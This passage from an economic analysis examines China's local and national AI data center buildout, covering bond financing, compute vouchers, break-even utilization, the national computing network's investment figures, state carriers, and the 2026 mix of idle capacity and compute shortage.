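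Provinces and regions also copy each other. One that waits risks losing investment to a neighbor with equally cheap land and power. According to sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers*, Guizhou began courting data centers in 2013, and Inner Mongolia adopted a strategy in 2016 to replicate its success. Shanxi, a northern province, attracted large data centers even though the central government left it out when choosing its national hubs. By 2024, companies and governments had announced projects worth almost three-quarters of the 400 billion yuan that planners expected the hubs to receive, although work on some hadn't started.

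Officials also expected data centers to help the local economy. China Services Info's *Wuhan computing centers serve industries* (2023), which promotes Wuhan's AI computing center, cites unnamed experts who estimate that each yuan invested in computing power generates 3 to 4 yuan of GDP. Even if this is roughly true for the country, a single city may gain less. Only about 80 million of Xuchang's 610 million yuan was for construction and installation. Most of the rest was for servers, software and related services, which Xuchang would largely have to buy from elsewhere. Much of the later benefit also depends on customers using the center.

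The property slump made these projects more attractive. Local governments had relied on land sales for income and on construction for growth, and both fell sharply after 2021. Data centers could employ some of the same contractors and attract some of the same investors. AIwire's *China’s Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) describes Chen's interviews with contractors, project managers and a server company executive. One project manager, who had worked in real estate, said that money was moving from property into AI data centers. A few interviews can't show how much money moved, but the timing is consistent with the manager's account.

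Most of the costs also come late. Xuchang's new bonds require only interest for the first five years. The city then repays 5 percent of the principal each year for five years and 15 percent a year for the last five. Bond and loan payments together come to about 24 million yuan in the fifth year and 62 million in the twelfth. At the prices the company assumes, the center would need to rent out about 10 percent of its capacity to cover the debt payments in the fifth year and about 25 percent in the twelfth, not counting running costs. An official who approved the project in 2023 and stayed for five years would leave before repayment of the new bonds' principal began.

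Careers and targets were not the only reasons for the building, though. In 2023 companies were scrambling to buy AI chips, the United States was tightening its export controls, and rents were very high. An honest official could have concluded that the city should build quickly. The mistake was to assume that the market would be the same when the center opened.

### Why private companies joined

Server makers had the simplest motive, since they are paid for the equipment whether or not the center finds tenants. Inspur, one of China's largest server makers, has a guide to AI computing centers on its website, written by the State Information Center (2020), a government research body. The guide defines these centers as public infrastructure. That definition was useful to companies selling servers to cities, because special-purpose bonds are meant for public-interest projects that earn some income.

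AI companies could get access to a center without paying for all of it. In January 2024, a local state-owned technology group and the AI company SenseTime opened a joint center on one floor of an office building in Shenzhen's Qianhai district, according to the Qianhai Authority (2024). In such a partnership, the state company can supply money and premises, while the AI company brings software, engineers and some of its own demand for computing. The city still has to check who pays if the AI company's demand falls.

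Other companies joined because their old business was shrinking. One listed smart-city contractor had no computing business when it went public in late 2022, but in the first half of 2025 it got 91 percent of its revenue from supplying and renting out AI servers. Its gross margin on this work had fallen from about 20 percent in 2023 to 12 percent, and five customers accounted for 93 percent of its sales.

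Some newcomers knew little about computing. Chen's article mentions a textile company and Lotus, which makes the flavoring MSG. Some companies hoped that an AI project would raise their share price, which could make the investment worthwhile for shareholders even if the center earned little. According to Sixth Tone, the scale of planned state spending also attracted speculators who built their own data centers.

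The better private partners brought customers. The data center company Chindata, which earns most of its revenue from ByteDance, signed a ten-year cooperation agreement in 2022 with the urban investment company of Zhangjiakou, a city near Beijing. The agreement gave Zhangjiakou a partner that had a large customer and a reason to expand near the capital, though it didn't guarantee that the racks would be full.

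### Compute vouchers

Cities have also tried to fill the centers by giving customers compute vouchers, funded by city or district budgets. Shenzhen's AI measures of December 2024 offer up to 500 million yuan in vouchers a year. The vouchers cover up to half of a model-training contract, or 60 percent for start-ups, with a limit of 10 million yuan. Hangzhou has set aside up to 250 million yuan a year. In Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan, a new data center has reportedly given vouchers to local technology firms.

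It's hard to tell how much new demand vouchers create. Suppose ten firms each rent 100,000 yuan of computing from a city's center, and vouchers cover half. Six would have rented there anyway, three moved from a center in another city, and one couldn't have afforded it without the voucher. The center can report ten voucher customers, but the city has gained only four and the country only one. The city has spent 500,000 yuan to add 100,000 yuan of computing use nationwide.

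These proportions are invented, and the real ones could be much better. Vouchers probably create the most new demand among start-ups and university laboratories, which have ideas to test but little cash, so Shenzhen's higher rate for start-ups makes sense. Vouchers are more likely to just move existing demand when neighboring cities each accept them only at their own local centers. A city could test this by comparing firms that received vouchers with similar firms that applied and narrowly missed out.

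Who benefits from the vouchers also depends on the market. Tenants keep most of the discount when many centers are half empty, because the centers have to compete on price. When chips are scarce, a center can raise its rent and keep much of the voucher money.

### When a center breaks even

A simple formula gives the share of the time that a center has to rent out a server in order to cover its costs:

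Break-even utilization = (K/L + iK + o) / 12p

K is the server's purchase price, L its working life in years, i the interest rate, o the yearly running cost and p the monthly rent. K/L is the purchase price divided evenly over the server's life, iK is a year's interest, and 12p is a full year's rent. "Utilization" here means the share of time that a customer is paying for the server, even if the customer leaves it idle.

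If a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips costs 2.4 million yuan, lasts five years and is bought with a 4 percent loan, it costs 480,000 yuan a year in depreciation and 96,000 in interest. Adding 200,000 yuan a year in running costs brings the total to 776,000. Chen reported that rents for such a server had fallen from a peak of around 180,000 yuan a month to 75,000 by early 2025.

| Case | Monthly rent (yuan) | Break-even utilization |
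|---|---|---|
| Peak rent | 180,000 | 36 percent |
| Early 2025 rent | 75,000 | 86 percent |
| Early 2025 rent, 2 percent interest | 75,000 | 81 percent |
| Early 2025 rent, three-year life | 75,000 | 122 percent |
| Early 2025 rent, running costs only | 75,000 | 22 percent |

At the peak rent, a center could make a profit even if its servers went unrented for more than half the year. At 75,000 yuan, it needs to be almost fully rented to make a profit. If newer chips make the servers obsolete after three years, the center loses money even if they are rented every day.

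The formula slightly overstates the cost because it applies interest to the full price throughout. If the owner repaid a fifth of the loan each year, the break-even point at 75,000 yuan would be about 82 percent. Interest is a small part of the total, so this correction changes little and cheap state credit helps surprisingly little. Even an interest-free loan would only lower the break-even point to 76 percent.

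Opening early would have made a much bigger difference. A center that collected the peak rent for one year and 75,000 yuan a month for the next four would have needed about 67 percent utilization to break even. Many of the centers that cities approved during the boom opened only after rents had fallen. Some may still benefit from a recovery, since prices for Nvidia's best chips were rising again by October 2026. At a rent of 120,000 yuan, a center would break even at 54 percent utilization, though an older server might not rent for that much.

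Long bonds can hide the problem for years. If the city bought the same server with a bond that required only interest payments at first, as in Xuchang, the center could pay its bills at 33 percent utilization and early 2025 rent. After five years the server would be at the end of its life, and the city would still owe the full 2.4 million yuan.

An owner that has already bought its servers has reason to consider only running costs when deciding whether to stay open. At 25 percent utilization and the early 2025 rent, each server brings in 225,000 yuan a year and costs 200,000 to run. Staying open therefore leaves the owner 25,000 yuan a year better off per server than closing, even though the purchase price and interest come to another 576,000 yuan a year. Closing probably makes sense only at some utilization below 22 percent, because an idle server uses less electricity.

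## The national computing network: plan, money and results

A center with idle servers could cover more of its costs if it could serve customers in other provinces. This is one reason the central government is building a national computing network. Planners want a company in Shanghai to be able to buy computing power without needing to know which city it comes from. The network may also be the largest recipient of central government money in Chinese AI compute, although the published figures differ by trillions of yuan.

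### From eight hubs to one network

The network began with Eastern Data, Western Compute, a plan to send data from the east to be processed in the west, closer to renewable energy. The NDRC first described the plan in March 2020 and launched it in February 2022. Hanso compares it to China's earlier projects to carry water from south to north, and gas and electricity from west to east. In 2022, about 80 percent of the country's compute was in the east and 70 percent of its renewable energy was in the west, according to Irene and Nick's *"Eastern Data, Western Compute" is Fake* in ChinaTalk.

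The NDRC chose eight hubs, with ten clusters of data centers inside them. Four hubs cover populous regions: Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta, the Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao area and Chengdu-Chongqing. The others are Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia. By June 2024, the hubs had received 43.5 billion yuan of direct investment. The head of the National Data Administration said this had led to more than 200 billion yuan of investment in total.

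Choosing hubs influenced where companies built but did little to connect the sites. In January 2025, three central bodies issued guidelines for a "national data infrastructure" that would include linked computing centers, with a target date of 2029. In April 2026, the leadership made computing one of its six infrastructure networks. Xinhua describes the official layout as "8+10+3," meaning the eight hubs, the ten clusters, and three zones that coordinate data centers with electricity supply.

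He Baohong, CAICT's chief engineer, told a conference in September 2026 that policy had shifted from building facilities to making sure businesses could find and use them, China Daily reported. But the six networks are also meant to raise domestic demand, and the NDRC wants construction to start quickly. New data centers add much more to investment figures than better use of existing ones does, and they do so as soon as work begins.

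### How the network would handle a job

The network can find AI chips for a customer only after data centers report what chips they have and how many are free. Gao Wen, director of Peng Cheng Laboratory, said in July 2026 that a shared database with real-time updates already covered about 70 percent of the country's computing resources, according to China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026).

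The centers also have to describe their machines in common terms. An hour on an AI chip isn't a standard unit like a kilowatt-hour, because chips can differ in speed, memory and the software they support, so a customer who knows only the rated speed can't tell whether a job will run.

A scheduling program then picks a center with enough suitable chips, an acceptable delay and a good price. The company's data travels there over fiber, the center runs the job and the results come back. Someone then bills the company and divides the money among the center, the telecom carrier and the platform that arranged the job. The bill may be for chip-hours or tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Xinhua's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026) lists scheduling and token billing among the services that should produce new platform companies,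 so this part of the market is still young.

Gao expects that for the next five years the network will coordinate work among selected participants, either inside one company or between firms that already cooperate. Letting jobs move freely among many providers could take one or two decades. On that timetable, computing would start to work like electricity between the late 2030s and the late 2040s.

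### Which jobs can move

| Job | Can a distant center do it? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Backup and archives | Yes | Earns little and needs no AI chips |
| Film rendering or overnight data analysis | Usually | Cost of moving large files |
| Answering chatbot requests | Usually | The model has to run on the center's chips |
| Controlling machines in real time | Rarely | Delay |
| Large training run at one site | Yes | Needs thousands of matching chips |
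| Large training run split among sites | Seldom | Links between sites are too slow |

Delay matters less than people often assume. Light in a fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip to a center 1,500 kilometers away takes at least 15 milliseconds. A chatbot usually needs much longer to start its answer. Yet an industry ministry newspaper cited by Irene and Nick found that delay makes many eastern companies unwilling to send work west. Some may have applications that need faster responses, but others may be more worried about losing control of their data.

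Transfer costs are a bigger obstacle for small customers. A private line of 1 gigabit per second costs about 160,000 yuan a month, according to 2025 findings by the Beijing Information and Telecommunication Association that Hanso summarizes. For some tasks, this is 75 percent of the total cost. The computing for such a task would cost about 53,000 yuan a month, less than the rent for one server with eight H100 chips in early 2025.

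A customer renting 100 of those servers would pay 7.5 million yuan a month, and the same line would add about 2 percent to the bill. High line costs therefore mainly deter small users, the ones a modest local center can serve best. Indirect routes add to the problem. Data from Qingyang, the cluster in Gansu, goes west to Lanzhou and then southeast to Xi'an before heading for the coast.

Some centers cannot run certain jobs because their machines are incompatible. For example, a center with only ordinary processors cannot run a job written for AI chips. Local governments and companies built the centers at different times, with different chips and operating systems, and the association complained that they had no national technical guidance. The plan to buy most of the network's chips from domestic suppliers could make the hardware more varied. Nine types of Chinese AI chips passed a government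 security review in May 2026 alone, according to Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*.

A large training run can move west as a whole, but splitting it among several sites is much harder. Chips at different sites work on different data and regularly have to combine their results. If a model has 100 billion parameters and each takes two bytes, one full exchange is 200 gigabytes. This would take 27 minutes over a 1-gigabit-per-second link and four seconds over a 400-gigabit-per-second link. Even four seconds is a long time if each training step lasts only ten.

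Engineers can reduce the wait by exchanging results less often or by computing while the data is in transit. China Unicom (2026) reports that it has a 400-gigabit optical network between hubs and has trained models across regions on mixed chips in large-scale production. It doesn't give the size of the models or say how much slower the training was.

Many data centers in western China have ended up storing data, which is the easiest work to move. Chinese analysts call this "Eastern Data, Western Storage." Storage fills racks and brings in some rent, but it doesn't justify a city's purchase of AI chips.

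### What was running by late 2026

The national service platform had more than 10,000 business users, 200 service providers, 2,000 computing products and 300 large models by September 2026, according to Xinhua. It was still connecting to regional platforms in the 31 provincial-level regions. The number of users is small for a national utility; China Mobile had 33.8 million government and business customers in June, according to its *2026 Interim Results* (2026).

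Carriers and local governments had built more than 70 transmission channels between hubs and major regions, and officials had approved 17 regional nodes for connecting different providers. The industry ministry announced that it could now monitor computing power nationwide. Officials who can see idle chips can at least question plans to buy more. These figures cover accounts, listings and connections, but not how much work the network has sent from one region to another, which would be the best measure of its success.

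The national supercomputing internet, a separate project, has more users. By September 2026 it had 1.7 million users and more than 250,000 accelerators, the chips that do most AI work, according to Dexter's *Китайским национальным суперкомпьютерным интернетом пользуется уже 1,7 млн человек* (2026). Its core site in Zhengzhou runs 60,000 domestic AI chips. If the total includes them, nearly a quarter of the network's accelerators are at one site, which is convenient for large jobs.

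Some of the official success stories are good uses of a data center, but they involve little movement of work over long distances and did not need a national network. Xinhua describes a computing center in Lichuan, a mountain city in Hubei province, that processes data from a satellite receiving station next door. A manager at the station's operator praised how close the two are. Langfang, where 36 data centers serve Huawei, JD.com and other companies, is about an hour's drive from Beijing.

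### The 2 trillion and 4 trillion yuan figures

In January 2025, Shen Zhulin, deputy head of the National Data Administration, said that data infrastructure would attract about 400 billion yuan of direct investment a year, or 2 trillion over five years. *National data infra design underway* (Fan, 2025) reports that this investment included networks, computing power and data security. The guidelines behind the figure mostly concerned data sharing. They describe a plan for a single catalog of public, corporate and personal data, with a secure network for using it (*Guidelines for National Data Infrastructure Construction*, translated by CSET).

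In June 2026, Bloomberg reported that the NDRC and other agencies were drafting a plan to spend around 2 trillion yuan on data centers over the next five years. Most of the money would come from central government debt, including ultra-long special treasury bonds, and from state investment funds. Bank loans and private capital would supply the rest. The plan left out spending by private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, who said the discussions were at an early stage.

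Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) responded that officials had given the same total 18 months earlier. The draft may well have grown out of that earlier projection. But Shen was predicting investment from all sources in a broad set of projects, while Bloomberg described public financing for data centers. If Bloomberg is right, the public financing is the new part.

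On July 31, 2026, the NDRC doubled the figure. Its spokesperson said the computing network would bring 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment from 2026 to 2030, mainly from enterprises, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). This is a forecast that no ministry is required to fund. The spokesperson attributed it to unnamed "relevant institutions", according to Liu's *“十五五”算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元* (2026).

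| Date | Who gave the figure | Trillion yuan | What it covers | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | National Data Administration | 2 | Data infrastructure, including computing | All investors |
| June 2026 | Unnamed sources on a draft plan | About 2 | Data centers and their connections | Mainly central debt and state funds |
| July 2026 | NDRC | 4 | The computing network | Mainly enterprises |
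| September 2026 | Industry ministry | 3.8 | Information infrastructure, including telecoms | Not specified |

These figures overlap, so adding them up would count much of the money several times. Assuming that the state supplies 2 trillion yuan and private companies another 2 trillion probably doesn't reconcile the two middle rows, because it leaves very little room for private spending. Tencent alone made capital investments of 52.8 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026, mainly in data centers and AI chips, according to CCTV's *利好！40000亿元！投资机会来了* (2026). At that rate it would spend more than 1 trillion yuan in five years, and ByteDance would spend another trillion at its planned 2026 rate. Together they would use up the private 2 trillion, leaving nothing for Alibaba and other companies.

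Some of this investment will go abroad, and the NDRC may count only projects in the network. Even so, the 4 trillion figure probably excludes much private spending or includes less than 2 trillion of public money.

Part of the confusion arises because "enterprises" includes state companies. If the finance ministry sold bonds and passed the money to China Mobile for a data center, Bloomberg could describe the project as financed by central debt and the NDRC could count it as enterprise investment, and both would be correct. The 4 trillion figure therefore doesn't show how much of the cost the state will bear.

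The NDRC's total is plausible for the capacity officials want. The industry ministry's target for 2030 is 9,800 EFLOPS of AI compute, about 8,200 more than at the end of 2025. The increase is equivalent to roughly 8.2 million H100 chips. At 300,000 yuan each, including their share of the server, they would cost about 2.5 trillion yuan, leaving 1.5 trillion of the NDRC's estimate for buildings, power and networks. Unless chips become much cheaper, 2 trillion yuan alone looks too small for the target.

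Reaching the target from the June 2026 level requires growth of about 40 percent a year, well below the 177 percent recorded in the year before. If the recent pace continued, China would reach it around the end of 2027.

### The state carriers

Bloomberg's sources expected state companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom to operate most of the planned data centers. Their current share of the market is much smaller. Including rented capacity, China Mobile had 112.7 EFLOPS of AI compute in June 2026, about 5 percent of the national total. China Unicom had 1.15 million standard racks, about 8 percent of China's total in March if both counts use the same definition.

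All three carriers are increasing their investment in computing quickly. The table shows the first half of 2026.

| Carrier | Profit (billion yuan) | Change in profit | Investment in computing | Interim dividend per share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 78.9 | Down 6.3 percent | 15.6 billion yuan, up about 70 percent | 2.51 yuan, up 0.3 percent |
| China Telecom | 19.6 | Down 14.9 percent | Up 97 percent | 0.16 yuan, down 11.4 percent |
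| China Unicom | 9.5 | Down 34.6 percent | About 8.9 billion yuan, up more than 80 percent | Not listed |

Most of the investment figures come from CCTV. China Telecom's profit and dividend figures come from The Standard's *China Telecom interim profit down 15pc slashes dividend by 11pc* (2026). China Unicom's investment is calculated as 37 percent of its capital spending, the share that went to computing.

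Profits fell too early for AI to be the cause. China Mobile and China Unicom both cite a change in value-added tax, and China Unicom also paid some staff costs earlier than usual. China Mobile's depreciation, the yearly charge for wear on its equipment, was almost the same as in the first half of 2025. But a company starts to depreciate a data center only when it is ready for use, so the effect of unfinished projects on profit is still to come. China Mobile's unfinished projects grew from 61.8 billion yuan to 97.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Li's *中国移动前三季度净利同比降7.9%，云算力等其他业务收入增长近10%* (2026).

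So far, the carriers have mostly paid for computing by spending less on other things. China Mobile planned to cut its total capital spending by 9.5 percent in 2026, to 136.6 billion yuan, and put more than 37 percent of its network investment into AI and computing, according to Quartr's *China Mobile (941) Q4 2025 earnings summary*. Because most of its 5G network is already built, it can afford to do this for a few years.

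Revenue is growing too, but from a low base. China Mobile earned 5.3 billion yuan from AI computing services in the first half of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier but only about 1 percent of its total revenue. China Unicom's revenue from AI computing centers rose 10.4 percent in the first nine months, according to iFeng's *中国联通2026年Q3净利润同比降31.3%，算力收入同比增长12.2%* (2026), far more slowly than its investment. New centers need time to find customers, so the gap doesn't prove the investment was a mistake, but it does mean the carriers are building ahead of demand. China Telecom calls its own approach "moderately ahead" (translated) in its third-quarter report, according to Yang's *中国电信：2026年第三季度净利润66.2亿元* (2026).

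### Why a carrier can accept a lower return

Suppose a data center costs 1 billion yuan and earns 40 million a year before financing costs. A private owner that borrowed 700 million at 5 percent would owe 35 million a year in interest. That would leave 5 million for shareholders who had put in 300 million, a return of less than 2 percent, and they would probably sell. A carrier could build the same center with cash that was earning 2 percent in a bank. It would give up 20 million a year in interest, and its profit would still rise by 20 million.

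China Mobile is especially well placed to do this. It had only 9.2 billion yuan of borrowings in September 2026, compared with 1.43 trillion yuan of shareholders' equity. It also owns fiber, sites and customer relationships that a new landlord would have to pay for. Writing off all its computing investment from the first half of the year would mean a loss of about a fifth of its profit for the same period, which would be embarrassing but would not threaten the company.

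Dividends limit how much the carriers can spend on computing. China Mobile paid its shareholders about 102 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, almost as much as the 106.2 billion it earned, and has promised to pay out at least as large a share of its profit in 2026 as in 2025. Its state parent owns 68.67 percent of the company, according to China Mobile's *2026年半年度报告摘要* (2026), and so received about 70 billion yuan of the dividends.

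If China Mobile withheld 10 billion yuan of dividends to build data centers, its state parent would give up nearly 7 billion and its other shareholders just over 3 billion. The state can therefore use a carrier to make private investors share the cost of its industrial policy. But if it does this too often, those investors will pay less for the shares, which will reduce the value of the state's own majority stake.

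The carriers also couldn't finance the draft plan alone. It would cost about 400 billion yuan a year, nearly twice their combined annual profit at the first-half rate. Even if China Telecom had spent its entire first-half capital budget of 32.4 billion yuan on computing, the three companies together would have invested only about 57 billion in six months, less than 30 percent of the pace the plan requires. If the state wants carriers to run most of the new centers, it will have to give them treasury money, let them borrow much more or accept smaller dividends.

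### Did compute move west?

Irene and Nick argue that the name "Eastern Data, Western Compute" does not describe what happened. CAICT's 2025 ranking of provinces by data center capacity puts Hebei, Guangdong and Jiangsu first, all in the east. Guizhou and Inner Mongolia come next, but seven of the top ten are eastern provinces or cities. They think most new compute went to cheaper land on the outskirts of rich cities. Three of the eight official hubs are regions around eastern megacities, so the hubs' large share of AI compute is not good evidence of a move west.

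The main economic criticism of the program is that planners overestimated the importance of cheap power. The NDRC justified the program by saying that electricity could make up 70 percent of a data center's operating costs, but operating costs exclude the chips and the building. ChinaTalk estimates that electricity is only about 5 percent of the total cost of a 400-megawatt AI data center over three years.

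A rough calculation supports them. A server with eight H100 chips, together with its cooling, uses perhaps 105,000 kilowatt-hours a year. Green electricity in Inner Mongolia costs about 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour. If an eastern center paid twice as much, moving the server to Inner Mongolia would save about 37,000 yuan a year, or half a month's rent for the server at the early 2025 price. A western center that left the server unrented for two more weeks each year would lose nearly all of that saving.

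Skilled staff are also scarce in the west. Irene and Nick cite a 2021 report that found that 87.5 percent of data center workers were in north, east and south China. That figure may understate the west's share, because Chinese statistics usually count Inner Mongolia as part of north China.

Inner Mongolia is the strongest evidence for the opposing view. It has natural cooling for almost ten months of the year, and signals take no more than 5 milliseconds to reach Beijing. By mid-2026, nine of the country's ten largest computing service providers had set up there, along with most of the leading private computing companies. In August 2026, the region signed 13 computing projects worth 136.1 billion yuan, according to CCTV. Signed projects can be scaled back or cancelled, but private companies, which had less reason than officials to care about a slogan, had already invested heavily in the region.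 CAICT's 2025 ranking also predates much of the recent growth.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Irene and Nick accept that Guizhou and Inner Mongolia may benefit, and much of Inner Mongolia's success comes from being near Beijing. Cheap power is also worth more to a company with its own computing work to run. At the prices above, a developer that keeps 10,000 servers busy would save about 370 million yuan a year, while a city with empty servers would save almost nothing. This helps explain why large companies chose Inner Mongolia even though many smaller western centers have struggled to find customers.

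The NDRC originally promised that data flowing west would also bring capital, skilled workers and industry, and narrow the gap between regions. There is less evidence of this for Gansu and Ningxia than for Inner Mongolia. Irene and Nick worry that the slogan encouraged poor provinces to borrow for data centers they would never fill. Some of that borrowing may still pay off if the network eventually brings them customers. But the servers may be obsolete in five years, long before Gao's one or two decades have passed.

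## Idle data centers beside a shortage of compute

In 2026 many Chinese data centers were partly empty while the country's best-known AI developers turned customers away because they had too few chips. Stories about the empty centers usually rely on one striking percentage, but these percentages vary widely, mostly because they measure different things.

### Where the figures come from

The best-known figure is that up to 80 percent of China's newly built computing resources were unused. Caiwei Chen popularized it in a March 2025 MIT Technology Review article, crediting the Chinese technology outlets Jiazi Guangnian and 36Kr. The figure is a maximum and covers only new capacity, so it can't serve as a national average. It is also unclear whether "unused" meant empty racks, servers without tenants or rented servers sitting idle.

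*Abundant electricity isn't enough*, published in May 2026 in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist, gives utilization rates as low as 20 to 30 percent for some data centers in western China. These rates describe the worst centers in that region, so they are a different finding from the earlier figure of 80 percent unused. The article compares them with an official goal of more than 60 percent, which the government set in 2021 as an average for data centers of all kinds.

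An average of about 32 percent has also circulated. A ChinaTalk reader called it "the number that travels" in a comment on Irene and Nick's article about western data centers, but gave no source, and the article contains no such average. The figure can't be used as evidence until we know who measured it and what they counted.

The lowest figure has little to do with AI because it measures the use of CPUs, the ordinary processors found in any server, rather than the chips that AI computing centers rent out. The State Information Center found that privately held servers used less than 5 percent of their CPU capacity, as Che reported in *Tech war* in October 2024. A report by Deloitte (2024) and Alibaba similarly puts use at no more than 5 percent for private clouds, which are servers that a company keeps for itself, but at about 40 percent for public clouds, which many customers share.

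Alibaba sells public cloud services, so it stood to gain from this contrast. But low use of private servers is also common outside China. According to Deloitte, some American government servers ran at 5 percent utilization before a consolidation program raised the rate to more than 65 percent, and Amazon's shopping business used less than 15 percent of its infrastructure on a typical day. Companies buy enough servers for their busiest hours, so their low average use is very little evidence of whether an AI center has customers.

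Data centers in western China had trouble filling their racks before the AI boom. Guizhou and Inner Mongolia started building large ones around 2015, but China Electronics News (2022) reported that western centers still had equipment in less than half of their rack space. Two months before the article appeared, the government had launched Eastern Data, Western Compute, which directed new investment to a region that already had plenty of empty rack space.

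| Figure | Date | Facilities covered | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 80 percent unused | March 2025 | Newly built computing resources | Not defined |
| As low as 20 to 30 percent used | May 2026 | Some western data centers | Not defined |
| About 32 percent used | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Under 5 percent used | 2024 | Companies' own servers | Work done by ordinary processors |
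| Under 50 percent filled | April 2022 | Western data centers | Racks with equipment in them |
| 71.4 percent filled | June 2026 | All computing facilities | Racks with equipment in them |

Only the last two rows use the same measure, and they cover different places and years.

### A center outside a western city

According to Irene and Nick's summary of a report in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, a western city built an AI computing center more than 20 kilometers out of town, where land was cheap and the weather cool. Equipment filled less than half of the racks, and utilization of the installed servers was below 30 percent. Running the center cost more than 30 million yuan ($4.4 million) a year.

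Together, the two rates mean the center did less than 15 percent of the work it could have done with full racks and busy servers.

The center's running costs were not especially high. Thirty-four servers with eight H100 chips each, rented out all year at the early 2025 rate of 75,000 yuan a month per server, would have covered them. The center's own servers were probably less valuable, and it would still have had to pay for its equipment. But a large center that can't earn as much as 34 H100 servers has a more serious problem than a temporary dip in rents.

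The same newspaper counted almost 150 AI computing centers in operation by late 2024 and nearly 400 more that local governments and companies were building or planning. It called this blind construction, out of touch with real needs.

### The shortage of 2026

People who warned early of a glut assumed that few users needed so much computing. In April 2024 Shan Zhiguang, a director at the State Information Center, said demand was limited because large AI models had no killer applications yet. Shan also thought many places were building data centers to suit their suppliers' sales plans.

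Applications soon arrived, and Chinese AI services went from handling about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024 to more than 140 trillion by March 2026, according to National Data Administration figures in TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* (2026). Token counts only roughly indicate computing use, because a small model needs much less computing per token than a large one, but better efficiency could hardly have offset a 1,400-fold increase.

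Video generation and agents account for part of the growth. Agents are programs that work through a task in many steps, calling a model at each one. Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, said an agent such as OpenClaw could use tens or even hundreds of times as many tokens per task.

Zhipu was among the first companies to run short of compute. In January 2026 it cut sales of its coding subscription to a fifth of their earlier level. It then raised prices and refunded subscribers in April, according to Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026). MiniMax had to suspend some of the services that other companies' software relies on, and Moonshot AI repeatedly restricted access to its Kimi model.

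Much richer companies were also short of compute. ByteDance switched off a phone feature of its Doubao assistant over the Spring Festival holiday to save chips, and Alibaba's Qwen unit stopped non-essential work. In April Alibaba Cloud withdrew its basic coding package from sale but kept a premium version, which often sold out.

Typical H100 rents also rose. They had fallen to between 50,000 and 60,000 yuan, presumably per month for an eight-chip server, which is too little to cover the full cost of a new server even if it never stands idle. By April 2026 they were 80,000 to 90,000 yuan. TrendForce's sources put the increase since October 2025 at only 20 to 30 percent. The discrepancy is probably because the newer price includes the cost of the rack.

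Some used equipment gained value. An H200 server that cost 2.45 million yuan in February 2025 was worth 3 million yuan when priced more than a year later. Straight-line depreciation over five years would have put its value below 2 million yuan by then. Part of the gain came from higher prices for memory and other components, so it doesn't only reflect demand for AI.

The rental market is also small. Xie Rendong, deputy general manager of Tencent Financial Cloud, estimates that rented computing power makes up about 5 percent of China's total supply. Rents therefore reflected demand for the best chips from customers who didn't have enough of their own, and they are not evidence of what a city could charge for an older domestic server.

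### Why idle chips did not end the shortage

As late as November 2026, Zheng Zheng, deputy general manager of Shanghai Science and Technology Network Communication, told a conference in Shanghai that the real problem was a surplus and a shortage of computing power at the same time. Zheng blamed mismatches in chip type, time of day and location (Yicai Global, *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*).

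Part of the problem is a mismatch between the chips data centers have and the chips companies need. In March 2026, an industry ministry newspaper cited by Irene and Nick found that some western hubs still consisted mainly of ordinary computing power, which doesn't help a company that needs AI chips. Some AI chips are hard to rent out too. A former SenseTime manager told Che that domestic chips worked only with certain models, so a company that wanted to use a foreign model had to find Nvidia chips elsewhere. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) reports that in July 2026 advanced capacity was scarce, while part of the country's low-end and mid-range capacity sat idle because of incompatible software and poor scheduling.

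Good engineers can make a chip much more valuable. The Guangdong branch of China Telecom tuned its software for running DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model on Huawei systems and raised the output of each chip by 2.5 to 4.3 times, according to CAICT. A center that can't do this would have to charge more than twice as much per token to earn the same income from the same hardware, and customers would probably go elsewhere.

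City-owned centers often lack such engineers. CAICT found that use varied widely among AI computing centers and singled out those led by local governments or state platforms as needing improvement. It described a habit of putting construction ahead of operation. Centers usually rent servers by the month for training large models but sell computing for inference and fine-tuning by the chip-hour. A city company that expected to sign a few long leases may have no system for selling thousands of small jobs.

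Cluster size matters because the biggest buyers need thousands of linked chips. CAICT estimates that about 90 percent of training jobs involve adapting models for particular industries, which a small center can handle. But the first long training run of a large model uses 90 to 99 percent of the model's total training compute. A city could therefore build a small center that suits most training customers and still sell little computing, because those customers need relatively little of it.

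In principle, small centers have better prospects in inference, because they can answer many users' requests independently, but they still have to find those users. The city of Wuxi, near Shanghai, runs a platform that pools 3,555 PFLOPS of AI compute from 20 centers. By the time of CAICT's 2025 study, it had served 17 companies and arranged deals worth about 24 million yuan. At the early 2025 rent, that would have rented about 27 H100 servers for a year, while the platform's capacity is equivalent to more than 440 such servers. The centers presumably have other customers, but the platform had not yet brought them much business.

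Location is a smaller obstacle than the stories about western centers suggest. Zheng said that the places with cheap power lack customers, who are in places short of power. Wu Hequan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, advised the west in 2022 to concentrate on work that could wait, including model training, and to leave inference to the east. That advice now looks too cautious, because many inference jobs can tolerate a few more milliseconds of delay. A center that followed it would also have competed for large training runs, which small clusters can't handle.

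Even well-run centers can have idle chips because demand varies over the day. Suppose a center has 100 chips, and customers want 130 for 14 hours a day and 30 for the other ten. The center turns people away every day, yet its chips are busy only 71 percent of the time. Such swings in demand could explain a utilization rate of 70 percent, but they are unlikely to explain one of 20 percent. Zheng pointed out that China has no time-of-use pricing for computing to shift work into the quiet hours. CAICT suggests using the same chips to serve users by day and train models at night.

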